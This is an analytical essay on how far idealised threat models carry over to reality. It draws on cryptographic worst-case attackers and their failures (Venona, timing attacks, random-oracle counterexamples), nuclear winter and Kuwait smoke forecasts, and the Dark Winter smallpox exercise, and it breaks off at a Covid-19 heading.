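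Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that a modeller can generally reverse an idealisation. Adding back a missing factor may change how the other parts of the model work, so that the model has to be rebuilt, which they call recomposing. Suppose the company's modeller replaces the perfect attacker with one who succeeds nine times in ten. She now has to decide what happens when he fails, which she didn't need to do when he always succeeded. If he has to give up, the 32-step attack works 3 per cent of the time. If he can try each step a second time, his success rate per step rises to 99 per cent and the attack works 72 per cent of the time. With three tries at each step, it works 97 per cent of the time. But every failure might also set off an alarm, so she needs to model the guards as well.

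If real intruders get three tries, the original model, which assumes a perfect attacker, is off by only three percentage points, while the model that corrects his skill but still gives him one try is off by 94. The original model's two false assumptions, that the attacker is perfect and that he gets only one try, roughly cancelled each other out. Correcting only some of a model's false assumptions can therefore make its predictions less accurate, even though each assumption is at least as realistic as before.

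A second difficulty that Knuuttila and Morgan describe is that the mathematics may depend on the false assumption, so a modeller can't relax the assumption without reformulating the whole model. A third is that theoretical concepts have to be made concrete, and there may be no obvious way to do this. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an economic man with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Knight later realised that such a man has no need to reason, and compared him to a slot machine. To make him realistic, an economist would have to give him intelligence, which is a much larger task than adding some ignorance and uncertainty.

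Finally, the modeller has to fit the model to a particular place and time. Knuuttila and Morgan mention experiments on relieving poverty, which often succeed at one site but do less well at another. They conclude that no single correction of a model will work everywhere. Something similar probably holds for threat models, so a success rate measured at one electricity company may be a poor guide to the rate at another.

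They also point out that modellers often start with a simple model, perhaps one borrowed from another field, rather than simplifying a full description of the target. These modellers have no full description to restore, and threat modellers are usually in this position. De-idealisation may still be possible, and Solow's successors are a good reason to try it, but a modeller shouldn't promise that the realistic version will look like the idealised one with a few corrections.

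### Models that are distorted throughout

Rice thinks that most philosophers who defend idealisations rely on a strategy of division. They assume that we can tell a real system's relevant features from its irrelevant ones, and that we can separate what a model's accurate parts contribute from what its false parts contribute. They then argue that the accurate parts match the relevant features, so the false parts distort only the irrelevant ones.

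Rice's main counterexample is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Physicists derive it by assuming, among other things, that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on each other and have statistically independent velocities. No real gas is like this. But without these assumptions, physicists can't use the statistical methods the derivation depends on, so Rice sees no accurate part of the model that would remain without them. He also argues that idealisations often distort features that do matter. For example, a standard model of heredity assumes an infinitely large population, although chance affects gene frequencies in every real population.

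Step-by-step correction does sometimes work, even in Rice's own example of gases. In 1873 the physicist van der Waals added terms to the ideal gas law for the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them, and his equation describes real gases better. Rice could answer that the new equation is still idealised, and that nobody would have known which terms to add without many measurements of real gases.

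Rice suggests that distorted models can still be useful because of universality, which means that systems with very different parts show the same large-scale pattern. Fluids and magnets behave alike near certain critical points, and many species have equal numbers of males and females although they differ in many ways, including how they inherit their sex. If a model belongs to the same class as its target, it can show how one quantity depends on another, even if the dependence arises for different reasons in each.

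Rice's approach is an alternative to correcting assumptions one at a time, but it is hard to use for catastrophes. Physicists know that magnets and fluids belong to the same class because they have measured both, whereas someone who claims this of a simple model and a future attack usually has measurements of only the model. Rice is also mainly concerned with explanation and understanding, and a model that correctly shows that more steps make an attack less likely may still give the wrong probability.

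### When the equations are slightly wrong

So far the examples have been about false values or missing factors. The equations themselves may also have the wrong form, which Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call structural model error. They show what it can do with an imaginary pond of fast-breeding fish. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold, so that it lies between 0 and 1. A student believes that next week's share will be

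4*r*(1 − *r*)

while the true rule is

0.9 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.1 × (16/5) × *r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³).

On a graph the two curves almost coincide. Over a single week, the student's forecast is never wrong by more than about 0.005.

The student knows he can't count the fish exactly, so he takes 1,024 starting values consistent with his count, runs each forward, and treats the spread of results as probabilities. Frigg and colleagues did the same with the true rule and compared the two sets of probabilities. They overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they were almost completely separate. By then the student thought that what actually happened was very unlikely and was confident of things that didn't happen.

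This happens because the student feeds each week's result back into his equation, which roughly doubles a small difference every week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week would grow to 0.64 by the eighth if it doubled each time, which is most of the range from an empty pond to a full one. The student allows for an uncertain fish count by using many starting values, but he applies the same wrong equation to all of them. With the true equation, the same method gave useful probabilities throughout. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear model with even a slight structural error may be no basis for decisions that depend on its probabilities. They also offer a general mathematical argument that the fish pond isn't a special case.

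Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that this is an argument by analogy from a simple example to large scientific models, especially climate models. They argued that differences between the cases limit the analogy. It also matters what is being forecast. The student's forecast for the eighth week is badly wrong, but his equation agrees with the true one to within about a percentage point on how often the pond will be more than half full over many years, which is about half the time.

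The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the demonstration is still a serious warning that a close match between a model and its target, even in every step, isn't enough to make the model's probabilities reliable. Whether the problem arises depends on the structure of the model. The 32-step calculation doesn't feed its results back into itself, so the modeller can calculate the effect of a small error in *p*. A model of an arms race or a spreading infection does feed its results back, so the modeller should find out how quickly small errors grow before attaching probabilities to particular dates.

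### Checks for transfer

Someone who wants to use an idealised threat model can test each conclusion separately with a few questions that cover most of the ways the defences above can fail.

1. What exactly does the modeller want to carry over: a possibility, a mechanism, a bound, a direction or a number?
2. Does she claim that the false assumption has a negligible effect, that it marks where the result applies, or that it is a first step? Has her answer changed under criticism?
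3. How far is the real case from the assumption, and how far can it be before the conclusion changes?
4. If she replaces the assumption, which other assumptions does she have to change with it?
5. If several models agree, what do they all still assume?
6. Does the model feed its results back into itself, and if so, how fast do small errors grow?
7. What evidence is there from the real system, or from one that resembles it in the ways that matter for this conclusion?

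## Does assuming the strongest possible attacker give a safe upper bound?

The obvious way to get an upper bound is to assume the strongest attacker imaginable and work out what that attacker could do. Cryptography is a good test of this method because cryptographers define their attackers mathematically and prove what those attackers can't do, and other people have spent decades trying to break the systems. When a system with a proof fails, cryptographers can usually work out which assumption failed.

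### An attacker with unlimited computing power

In 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote a classified report on secrecy, which he later published as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Shannon assumed an attacker who intercepts the whole encrypted message, knows how the cipher works, and has unlimited time and computing power, lacking only the key.

The one-time pad defeats even this attacker. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random letters as long as the message, and use it only once. To encrypt, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0 and going back to A after Z. With the key XMCKLQ, for example, ATTACK becomes XFVKNA.

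The attacker can try all 309 million six-letter keys, but this gives him every possible six-letter message. The key UBQGAX turns XFVKNA back into DEFEND, and nothing in the intercepted letters favours one key over the other. In general, exactly one of the 26ⁿ equally likely keys turns a given message *m* of *n* letters into a given encrypted text *c*. So

P(*c* | *m*) = 1/26ⁿ

for every *m*, and by Bayes' rule P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). The attacker learns how long the message is and nothing else.

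Real attackers have less computing power than the attacker Shannon assumed, so they can't do better against the same one-time pad, and the worst case gives a sound upper bound. According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon's paper also proves that every theoretically unbreakable cipher must have the same requirements as the one-time pad. The key must be random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused.

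### The pads that Soviet intelligence used twice

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence encrypted its telegrams with one-time pads, but American analysts still read some of them in the project now known as Venona. According to the NSA, the company that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, is less certain about the cause, but adds that the Soviets distributed the duplicates so cleverly that their own users didn't notice.

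If a sender adds the same key *k* to two messages, anyone who intercepts both can subtract one encrypted text from the other:

(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂.

With the key gone, an analyst who guesses a word in one message can work out what stands at the same place in the other and check whether it makes sense. The Soviet clerks had also encoded their messages before adding the key, which made the work much harder. Hatch notes that even when a page was used twice, analysts could not be sure of recovering the message, and that they had to develop new statistical methods.

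The codebreakers first had to find pairs of messages that shared key. In October 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock and his team saw signs that the Soviets might have reused key. In November 1944, the NSA reports, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the Soviets were sending some groups of key unencrypted within their messages. If the same group appeared in the correct position in two messages, both had been encrypted with the same page of key. About 2,900 Soviet intelligence messages are now open to the public, according to the CIA's *Venona*.

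These analysts had far less computing power than Shannon's attacker, yet they succeeded where he would have failed. Shannon's theorem is still correct, but it covers a defender who never uses a page of key twice, and the Soviet Union reused pages. Assuming unlimited computing power overstates the danger, but assuming a perfect defender understates it, so the two together don't give an upper bound on the risk to a real intelligence service. Making the attacker stronger couldn't have revealed this, because his computing power was already unlimited.

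The mistake happened at the company that made the pads, so the officers who used them may have followed every rule. A modeller who wants a bound therefore has to examine the defender's suppliers as well as the defender.

### An attacker who controls the network

Shannon's attacker only listens. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Dolev and Yao described a saboteur who may also impersonate users and alter messages. They wanted to make "very few assumptions on the behavior of the saboteur" so that their results would cover many kinds of attack. In what is now called the Dolev-Yao model, the attacker controls the whole network.

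Suppose Anna wants to send Bob a secret using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to Bob but only Bob can decrypt it. She sends her name along with the encrypted secret. Bob confirms receipt by re-encrypting the secret so that only the person named on the message can read it, and sending it back. Someone who only listens cannot learn the secret. But a saboteur can intercept Anna's message, replace her name with his own and pass it on to Bob, who will then send the secret back in a form the saboteur can read. The saboteur has not broken any encryption, so a stronger cipher would not prevent this attack.

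The Dolev–Yao model is very good at finding mistakes like this one. It is less good at showing that a system is secure, because it treats encryption as perfect. In the model, an attacker without the key cannot learn anything about an encrypted message or change it in a useful way.

An attacker can change a message encrypted with a one-time pad without knowing the key. Suppose a bank encrypts an order to pay $1,000 with a pad of random digits, and a saboteur knows where in the order the amount appears. If he adds 8 to the first encrypted digit of the amount, the receiving bank decrypts an order for $9,000. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help him. A protocol that is secure against the Dolev–Yao attacker can therefore allow this attack, even if its cipher is unbreakable against Shannon's attacker.

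Cryptographers have partly closed this gap by de-idealising the model. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built an idealised library of cryptographic operations that researchers can use much as they use the Dolev–Yao model, and proved that a real implementation of it is secure against active attacks. They then used the library to prove the security of a well-known protocol for checking identities, which others had proved only over what the three call "unfounded abstractions". Their proof supports applying such results to systems built with an implementation like theirs, but not to the bank's pad.

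### An attacker with a stopwatch

Some attackers use information that a model leaves out. Suppose a door has a four-digit code, and the lock checks the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one. Someone who only sees whether the door opens may need 10,000 attempts. Someone who can also measure how long the lock takes to reject a code can find the digits one at a time, in at most ten attempts each, or 40 in total.

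In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that a subtler version of this works against real cryptographic software. The time a computer takes to calculate with a secret key may depend on the key's digits. An attacker who collects many timings can guess the key piece by piece and use statistics to check each guess. Kocher's targets included implementations of RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two of the main methods of public-key cryptography.

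The standard models of the time described attackers by the messages they could see or send and by how much they could compute, but left out their ability to measure time. Giving the attacker a million times more computing power would therefore have taught a modeller nothing about this danger. An attacker with unlimited computing power who gets 100 attempts at the door will probably fail, while a patient amateur with an accurate enough stopwatch will get in.

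"The strongest possible attacker" is ambiguous because an attacker can be strong in several ways. A modeller can't assume maximum strength in all of them, because an attacker with no limits could steal the key, and no cipher would be secure against him. Every useful proof in cryptography assumes the attacker lacks some ability, and the bound fails if a real attacker has it.

### A hash function that nobody can look inside

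A hash function is a public procedure that turns text of any length into a short string, for example one of 256 bits. Good hash functions produce strings that look random, and cryptographers use these functions in signatures, encryption and many other schemes. But it is often very hard to prove anything about a scheme that contains a real hash function.

In the random oracle model, cryptographers replace the hash function with an imaginary machine that returns a random string for each new text and the same string whenever that text is sent again. Everyone, including the attacker, can query the machine, but nobody can see inside it. After proving a scheme secure in this model, the designers replace the machine with a real hash function.

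Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) examined this last step in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*. A real hash function has a short description that the attacker can read, run and study, so the random oracle is an idealisation that favours the defender. Bellare and Rogaway, who first set out the method explicitly, had warned that a proof in the model doesn't guarantee the security of the real scheme. But many cryptographers believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness of the particular hash function.

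A system that is secure in the random-oracle model can be insecure in practice. Suppose a server uses the hash function *f* and reveals its secret key to anyone who sends a text *m* for which the oracle's answer equals *f*(*m*). In the model, the oracle's answer is a random 256-bit string, so each attempt succeeds with a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. In the real system, *f* replaces the oracle, so the two values always match and any text makes the server reveal its key.

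This server would be safe with a different hash function. Canetti and colleagues constructed schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function, even if someone picks the function at random after the designers have finished. Roughly, the server now treats the attacker's text as a computer program, and reveals its secret if the program's output matches the oracle's answer to that same text. No program can match a random oracle, except by extraordinary luck. But every real hash function is a program, so the attacker can send the code of the server's own hash function. The server doesn't have time to run every program it might receive, so the attacker also sends a short proof of the program's output, which the server can check quickly.

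Nobody would build such a server on purpose, and Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural". They didn't claim that any published scheme had the same flaw. But they could add the flaw to practically any cryptographic application without making it less secure in the model, so a proof in the model can't rule out the flaw.

The three drew different conclusions and printed them separately. Canetti thought the model a bad abstraction for analysing security. A proof normally shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a famous hard problem, and he pointed out that this assurance disappears when a real hash function replaces the oracle. Goldreich accepted the model as a sanity check, since designers should discard a scheme that fails even there, but he advised against publishing proofs that rely on it while people misunderstood them. Halevi considered the model a very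 useful engineering tool and preferred standards with such proofs to standards without them. He wondered whether its success was luck, whether attacks were still to come, or whether the schemes in use shared some unidentified feature that made them safe. He also hoped for "less artificial" examples of failure.

### Are the failures contrived?

A less artificial example appeared in 2025. Suppose a customer pays a company to run a long program and wants to check the result without running it again. In an interactive proof, the company states its result and the customer then asks random questions about it. In a simplified version, the company's claimed result corresponds to a straight line, and the customer checks at a random point whether it meets the line for the true result. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the customer picks one of a million possible points after the company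 has committed to its claim, a false claim passes at most one time in a million. But a company that knew the point in advance could easily choose a false line that meets the true one there.

Live questions are inconvenient if thousands of people want to check the same proof. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the company calculates the questions itself by applying a hash function to everything it has committed to so far. This is safe for suitable protocols in the random oracle model, because the company can't predict the question and every change to its claim produces a new random question.

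Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked this method for proofs based on GKR, a protocol that developers use in practice. In their attack, the program whose result the company has to prove runs the hash function as one of its steps. It can therefore calculate the question in advance and produce an output that differs from the claimed one but passes the check. No program can do this in the random oracle model, because the oracle has no code to copy. Changing the hash function doesn't help, since an attacker can write a suitable program for each one.

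Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, describes the earlier counterexamples as contrived and the protocols in the 2025 attack as natural. He extends the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, in cases where a program generates the statement to be proved. He also proves that a repair works, which is to make the first question depend on the generated statement rather than on the program that generates it. The hash-based proof is then as sound as the underlying protocol without the generating step.

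In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the situations covered by the 2025 result "highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. The malicious program is indeed odd, but whether that should reassure anyone depends on who chooses the program. A customer who writes her own has no reason to include the trick, but some modern systems let strangers submit programs, and an attacker will design whatever program he needs. An unnatural counterexample is unlikely to arise by accident, but its unnaturalness is a much weaker defence against people who look for such cases on purpose.

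Recent papers differ in whether they rely on an idealised hash function. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) limits its proof to the interactive version and makes no claim about the Fiat–Shamir version, citing the 2025 attack. *VRMaaS* (2026), which describes a system for proving that a company has run the model it promised when scoring an AI's answers, still treats its hash function as a random oracle. Under that assumption, a cheat who queries the hash function *Q* times gains a chance of at most *Q*/2^κ, where κ is the length of the hash in bits. With 2⁸⁰ queries and 256 bits this is 2⁻¹⁷⁶, which is negligible. The bound covers cheats who only query the hash function, however often, but not those who exploit its code, though that alone doesn't mean that such an attack on this system exists.

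### When a worst case is an upper bound

Setting an idealised quantity, such as the attacker's skill, to its maximum gives an upper bound on harm if, with everything else held fixed, harm never falls as that quantity rises (monotonicity). The model's other assumptions must also not understate the danger, and the bound covers only the paths to harm that the model includes. In the Venona case, another assumption understated the danger, and timing attacks used a path that the models left out.

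In cryptography, a stronger attacker usually does at least as well as a weaker one by definition, because cryptographers ask what an attacker could achieve, and the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Threat modellers more often ask how much harm will occur, and a stronger attacker can sometimes cause less.

Suppose a gang wants a ransom from the electricity company. A flawless intruder opens the circuit breakers, waits a day for the money and restores the power without damaging anything. A clumsy intruder tries the same plan but wrecks a generator by reconnecting it out of step with the grid, leaving the city short of power for weeks. The earlier bound of one day holds only for intruders who carry out the five steps as planned, because here the less skilled intruder does more harm.

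In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He apparently didn't mean to disable the computers, but he had set the program to copy itself far too often, even onto computers that already had it, and thousands of machines slowed down or stopped working. A modeller who assumed a perfect programmer with the same aims would have predicted a nearly invisible program, and so would have underestimated the damage.

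A more capable attacker can also do less harm because defenders react. The company may disconnect its control computers when it faces an obviously formidable attacker, but overlook a mediocre one who then gets through. The harm may therefore be greatest when the attacker is moderately capable.

A modeller who isn't sure that harm rises with an attacker's skill can calculate the harm at several skill levels and take the largest figure. This would have included the harm done by the clumsy intruder, if her model allowed him to damage generators. But no skill level represents a storm, or an engineer who opens the wrong breaker by mistake. If she finds paths to harm by asking what a clever enemy would plan, she will miss the unplanned ones, so she needs to look for those separately.

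### Herley's objection

Even a sound upper bound can lead to bad advice. Security experts often argue that because an attacker could do something, everyone must defend against it. Herley objects that no observation could show such advice to be wrong (*Unfalsifiability of security claims*, 2016).

A single successful attack on someone who uses a defence refutes the claim that the defence is sufficient. To refute the claim that a defence is necessary, we would have to find someone who is secure without it, and we can never observe that a person will not come to harm in the future. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a thief might still guess it tomorrow, so his experience doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

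The same asymmetry affects assumptions about attackers. A successful attack will show a modeller that she was wrong to assume an attacker couldn't do something, but nothing will show her that she was wrong to assume he could. Worst-case models mostly contain the second kind of assumption, so experience adds defences to the list but never removes any, which Herley describes as a ratchet.

Assuming the strongest possible attacker can lead to demands that are impossible to meet. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a set of talk slides, gives the example of two familiar rules, that passwords should be strong and random and that nobody should use the same one twice. Someone with 100 accounts and 40 random bits in each password has to remember 4,000 bits, plus 524 more to know which password belongs to which account. This takes about as much effort as memorising 1,361 digits of pi.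 Each rule protects against a real attack, but hardly anyone can follow both from memory.

If harm never falls as attackers get stronger, a defence that stops the strongest possible attacker also stops weaker ones. But a defence we would need against the strongest attacker may not be needed against the attackers who exist. For example, Shannon's theorem shows that perfect secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a key as long as the message, as in a one-time pad. Online shops encrypt long messages with keys of 128 or 256 bits, and it would be a mistake to tell them that they need one-time pads.

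The best reply to Herley is therefore to use worst cases only to claim that a security measure is sufficient, a use he accepts. As he notes, nobody claims that Diffie–Hellman is the only way to agree on a secret key, and its users need only a proof that it is enough, given stated limits on the attacker. His argument also allows claims with a deadline. "A thief will guess this password within a year" can turn out to be false, and if it does, someone deciding which defences are worth adopting can learn from it.

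*Guarantees in Security* (2024) adds that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as Popper said of scientific theories and Lakatos of mathematical theorems. The history of the random oracle is a good example, since cryptographers learned more from each counterexample about which schemes they could trust. This is harder to do for catastrophes, because the event that refutes a claim of sufficiency may be the catastrophe itself. But counterexamples can sometimes be found without a disaster. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found theirs by mathematics, and Fenzi proved that a repair works.

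## How have idealised models of past threats compared with events?

Cryptographers can find out by analysis alone that a model is wrong. Modellers of nuclear war and epidemics usually have to check their models against smaller events, old records and better calculations, because the catastrophe they describe has not happened. Even when it does happen, as with Covid-19, the comparison can be difficult because people react to the threat, and the model may have assumed that they would not.

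### Nuclear winter

Soot from burning cities absorbs sunlight and cools the ground below. How long the cooling lasts depends on how high the soot rises. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), particles that mix with water stay in the lower atmosphere, the troposphere, for only about a week. They can stay for years in the stratosphere above, where there is hardly any rain to remove them.

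*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) calculated the effect of a large nuclear war with a one-dimensional model, which represents the whole atmosphere as a single column of air without winds, coasts or weather systems. The model used the year's average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, so sea air could not warm the continents. In the main scenario, as the National Academies summarise it, weapons with a total yield of 5,000 megatons produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke. Land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fall to about −23°C, up to 35°C below normal. The modellers knew that leaving out the ocean's warmth made this result too cold, and suggested reducing the temperature drop by about 30 per cent.

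Three-dimensional models included the winds and oceans that earlier models had left out. In 1984 Covey, Schneider and Thompson placed a fixed band of smoke over the northern mid-latitudes and found that the land there cooled by about 25°C in July, 18°C in April and only 4°C in January. A model with average sunlight can't show this seasonal difference. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Thompson and Schneider also let the smoke particles clump together and fall out with the rain. They included the heat that smoke radiates down to the ground, which by itself made the surface about 6°C warmer. In this model, the same amount of smoke caused much less cooling than in earlier studies, and they considered the apocalyptic version of nuclear winter extremely unlikely.

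Turco, Toon and colleagues, who built the 1983 model, thought that less had changed. In 1990 their *Climate and Smoke* put average midsummer cooling on land in the northern mid-latitudes at 10 to 20°C, compared with 10 to 25°C for land in the original study. They explained that many corrections had offset one another. Estimates of some flammable materials had fallen to between a half and a third of the earliest figures, but their estimate of the soot from each tonne of fuel had risen five- or sixfold. They also now thought that rain would remove at most 10 to 25 per cent of the soot straight away, rather than 25 to 50 per cent of the smoke. Correcting only the fuel estimates would have made the danger look much smaller. The similarity between the 1983 and 1990 results is therefore weak evidence that the original inputs were right.

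### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to oil wells in Kuwait, and scientists could apply their smoke models to a real case. Carl Sagan, one of the five scientists behind the 1983 study, said on television that the effects would be very similar to those of the volcano Tambora, whose 1815 eruption led to crop failures in Europe and North America (Zimmer, 1992). *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that smoke might cover 20 to 40 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere, and that even if it covered only South Asia, frost and drought could endanger the food of hundreds of millions of people. The article described this as uncertain but likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

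These warnings depended on self-lofting. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot with it. Turco calculated that a significant amount of smoke might reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere.

Other forecasters expected smaller effects. Richard Small assumed that the fires would produce less smoke and thought that most of it would rise only about three kilometres. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected a strong local effect but little change in global temperatures. Zimmer adds that British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon, which was close to what happened.

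Two research aircraft flew through the smoke in May and June. Hobbs and Radke reported in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that they never detected smoke above about 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled 1,600 kilometres, while the stratosphere in the region began at about 13 kilometres. The fires were producing about a twentieth as much soot as in some worst-case predictions. The smoke was also paler than expected, partly because it contained salt from the oil fields. Its particles attracted water, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days.

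The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, and Kuwait was sometimes about 11°C colder than normal. The warnings were right that thick smoke cools the ground, but they were wrong about how much soot there would be and how high it would go. The fires were not intense enough to push the smoke through the stable layers of air above the Gulf, and although Hobbs and Radke saw some self-lofting, the sun's heat didn't lift the smoke much further.

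These measurements also bear on nuclear winter. Recent nuclear winter calculations had assumed that burning petroleum turns 6 per cent of its mass into soot and that petroleum supplies about 34 per cent of all the soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6 and 2.8 per cent in two burning pools of oil, which they thought were the best comparison with fires in a nuclear war. Replacing 6 per cent with the average of these two figures, 2.2 per cent, lowers the estimated total soot by only about a fifth.

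Kuwait was also a poor test of how high smoke would rise from a burning city, because a firestorm can be far more intense than separate oil-well fires. Self-lofting works much better once smoke is high. The National Academies report that smoke from Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Smoke from a 2017 wildfire circled the Earth in the stratosphere for more than eight months. Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* adds that this was about 40 per cent shorter than scientists had calculated, because they hadn't expected reactive oxygen to break the smoke down.

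### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Since 2007, much of the argument has been about smaller wars. Toon and colleagues (2007) imagined two countries that each suffer 50 explosions the size of the Hiroshima bomb in crowded city districts. They assumed that each explosion burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that there are 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. Their soot estimates ranged from 0.85 to 5.22 million tonnes, depending on the country. Robock and colleagues (2007) put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere of a climate model. In the simulation, average global surface temperature fell by 1.25°C and precipitation by about 10 per cent, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years.

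Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires themselves instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. They modelled the fuel on a generic American suburb and found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, with no statistically significant effect on temperature. But when they simulated 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, they too found cooling, of up to 2°C. The two groups therefore roughly agree on the effect of 5 million tonnes, but their estimates of how much soot would rise high enough differ by a factor of more than 20.

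Both groups generalised from a single place. Hiroshima may not be typical, since the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area. Possible reasons include less fuel, more firebreaks, and hills that shielded buildings from the heat. An American suburb is also a doubtful substitute for the centre of a crowded Asian city, and in 2019 Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected that Reisner's group had chosen an area with too little fuel. Varying the fires is more informative. Wagman and colleagues (2020) did this and found a negligible effect on the climate when smoke stopped between 2 and 4 kilometres, and increasing effects as hotter fires put more of it into the upper troposphere.

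Uncertainty about soot matters less in a large war than in a regional one. In simulations that Thompson published in 1985, before he added the removal of smoke by rain, 60 million tonnes of smoke in July cooled northern mid-latitude land by 14°C, 180 million by 23°C and 540 million by 26°C. Once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, tripling the amount adds only a few degrees of cooling. In a regional war, an error by a factor of 20 can make the difference between a measurable effect and none.

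In their 2025 report, the National Academies found relatively large uncertainty about fires and their emissions, and about the human response. They did no modelling of their own and did not say which group was right. They criticised earlier studies for simplistic assumptions about how high smoke first rises, and some for assuming that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

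The Academies recommended running many models on common scenarios and comparing the results. This would be a form of robustness analysis, most useful if the models represented fires in different ways. If every climate model starts with the same 5 million tonnes of soot at the same height, their agreement won't settle the dispute between Reisner's group and its critics.

### Smallpox

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes a two-day exercise in June 2001 in which former senior officials played the US government during smallpox attacks on three American cities. The scenario assumed that the attackers infected 3,000 people and that each patient infected ten more. In the worst case, if nobody contained the disease, the fourth generation would reach 3 million cases and a million people would die.

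No such attack has happened, so we can only compare the assumed rate with past outbreaks. In *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001), Gani and Leach studied isolated populations before the twentieth century, in which hardly anyone was immune, and 30 later outbreaks in Europe. They estimated that without controls each patient would infect between 3.5 and 6 others in a population without immunity. Starting again from 3,000 people, multiplying three times by 3.5 gives about 129,000, while multiplying three times by 6 gives 648,000.

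| People infected by each patient | Cases in the fourth generation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000,000 |
| 6 | 648,000 |
| 3.5 | about 129,000 |

At the lower end of Gani and Leach's range, the transmission rate is about a third of the one in Dark Winter, but the fourth generation of cases is 23 times smaller. The model calculates each generation from the one before, so an error in the rate compounds, which is the kind of error growth the checks for transfer are meant to catch.

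A rate of ten can be realistic before doctors recognise the disease. Gani and Leach thought that hospitals had doubled transmission early in the European outbreaks, and doubling their range gives 7 to 12. In Yugoslavia in 1972, the first patient infected 11 people, who infected about 140 more. The government then vaccinated around 18 million people and quarantined contacts, and the outbreak ended with 175 cases. The 3 million cases result mainly from the assumption that the rate stays at ten for three generations, even though everyone knows about the epidemic by then.

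O'Toole and her colleagues argued that a lower transmission rate would have been unreasonably optimistic, which is a fair defence of a worst-case assumption. One of the exercise's main lessons, that the United States had too little vaccine, didn't depend on that rate. The country had only 12 million doses in the exercise, and the players soon had to ration them. Meltzer and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, assumed that each patient infects only three others and still recommended stockpiling 40 million doses.

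The US vaccination campaign of 2003 ran into trouble over a different assumption, that enough health workers would volunteer. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers before any attack, although he said the government had no information that one was imminent. It is hard to tell how much Dark Winter contributed to this decision, because the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters and the approach of war with Iraq came between the exercise and the plan. The government hoped about 500,000 health workers would volunteer in the first stage, and planned to offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers in the second. By the end of 2003, fewer than 40,000 civilians had accepted it, about 8 per cent of the first target.

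The plan required volunteers to accept a known risk to protect against a danger whose probability nobody would state. Officials expected the vaccine to cause 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions and one or two deaths per million people vaccinated for the first time. Reports of heart problems made volunteers more cautious, and Congress didn't pass a law to compensate people harmed by the vaccine until April 2003. In its official assessment, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the Institute of Medicine criticised the government for never adequately explaining its reasons for the policy. It also found that nobody could say how much better prepared the country had become, because there was no clear definition of preparedness.

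The case for the smallpox vaccination campaign depended on how likely an attack was, and Dark Winter had assumed that one would happen. A better estimate of transmission therefore wouldn't have saved the campaign, and the low uptake isn't evidence about how fast smallpox spreads.

### Covid-19

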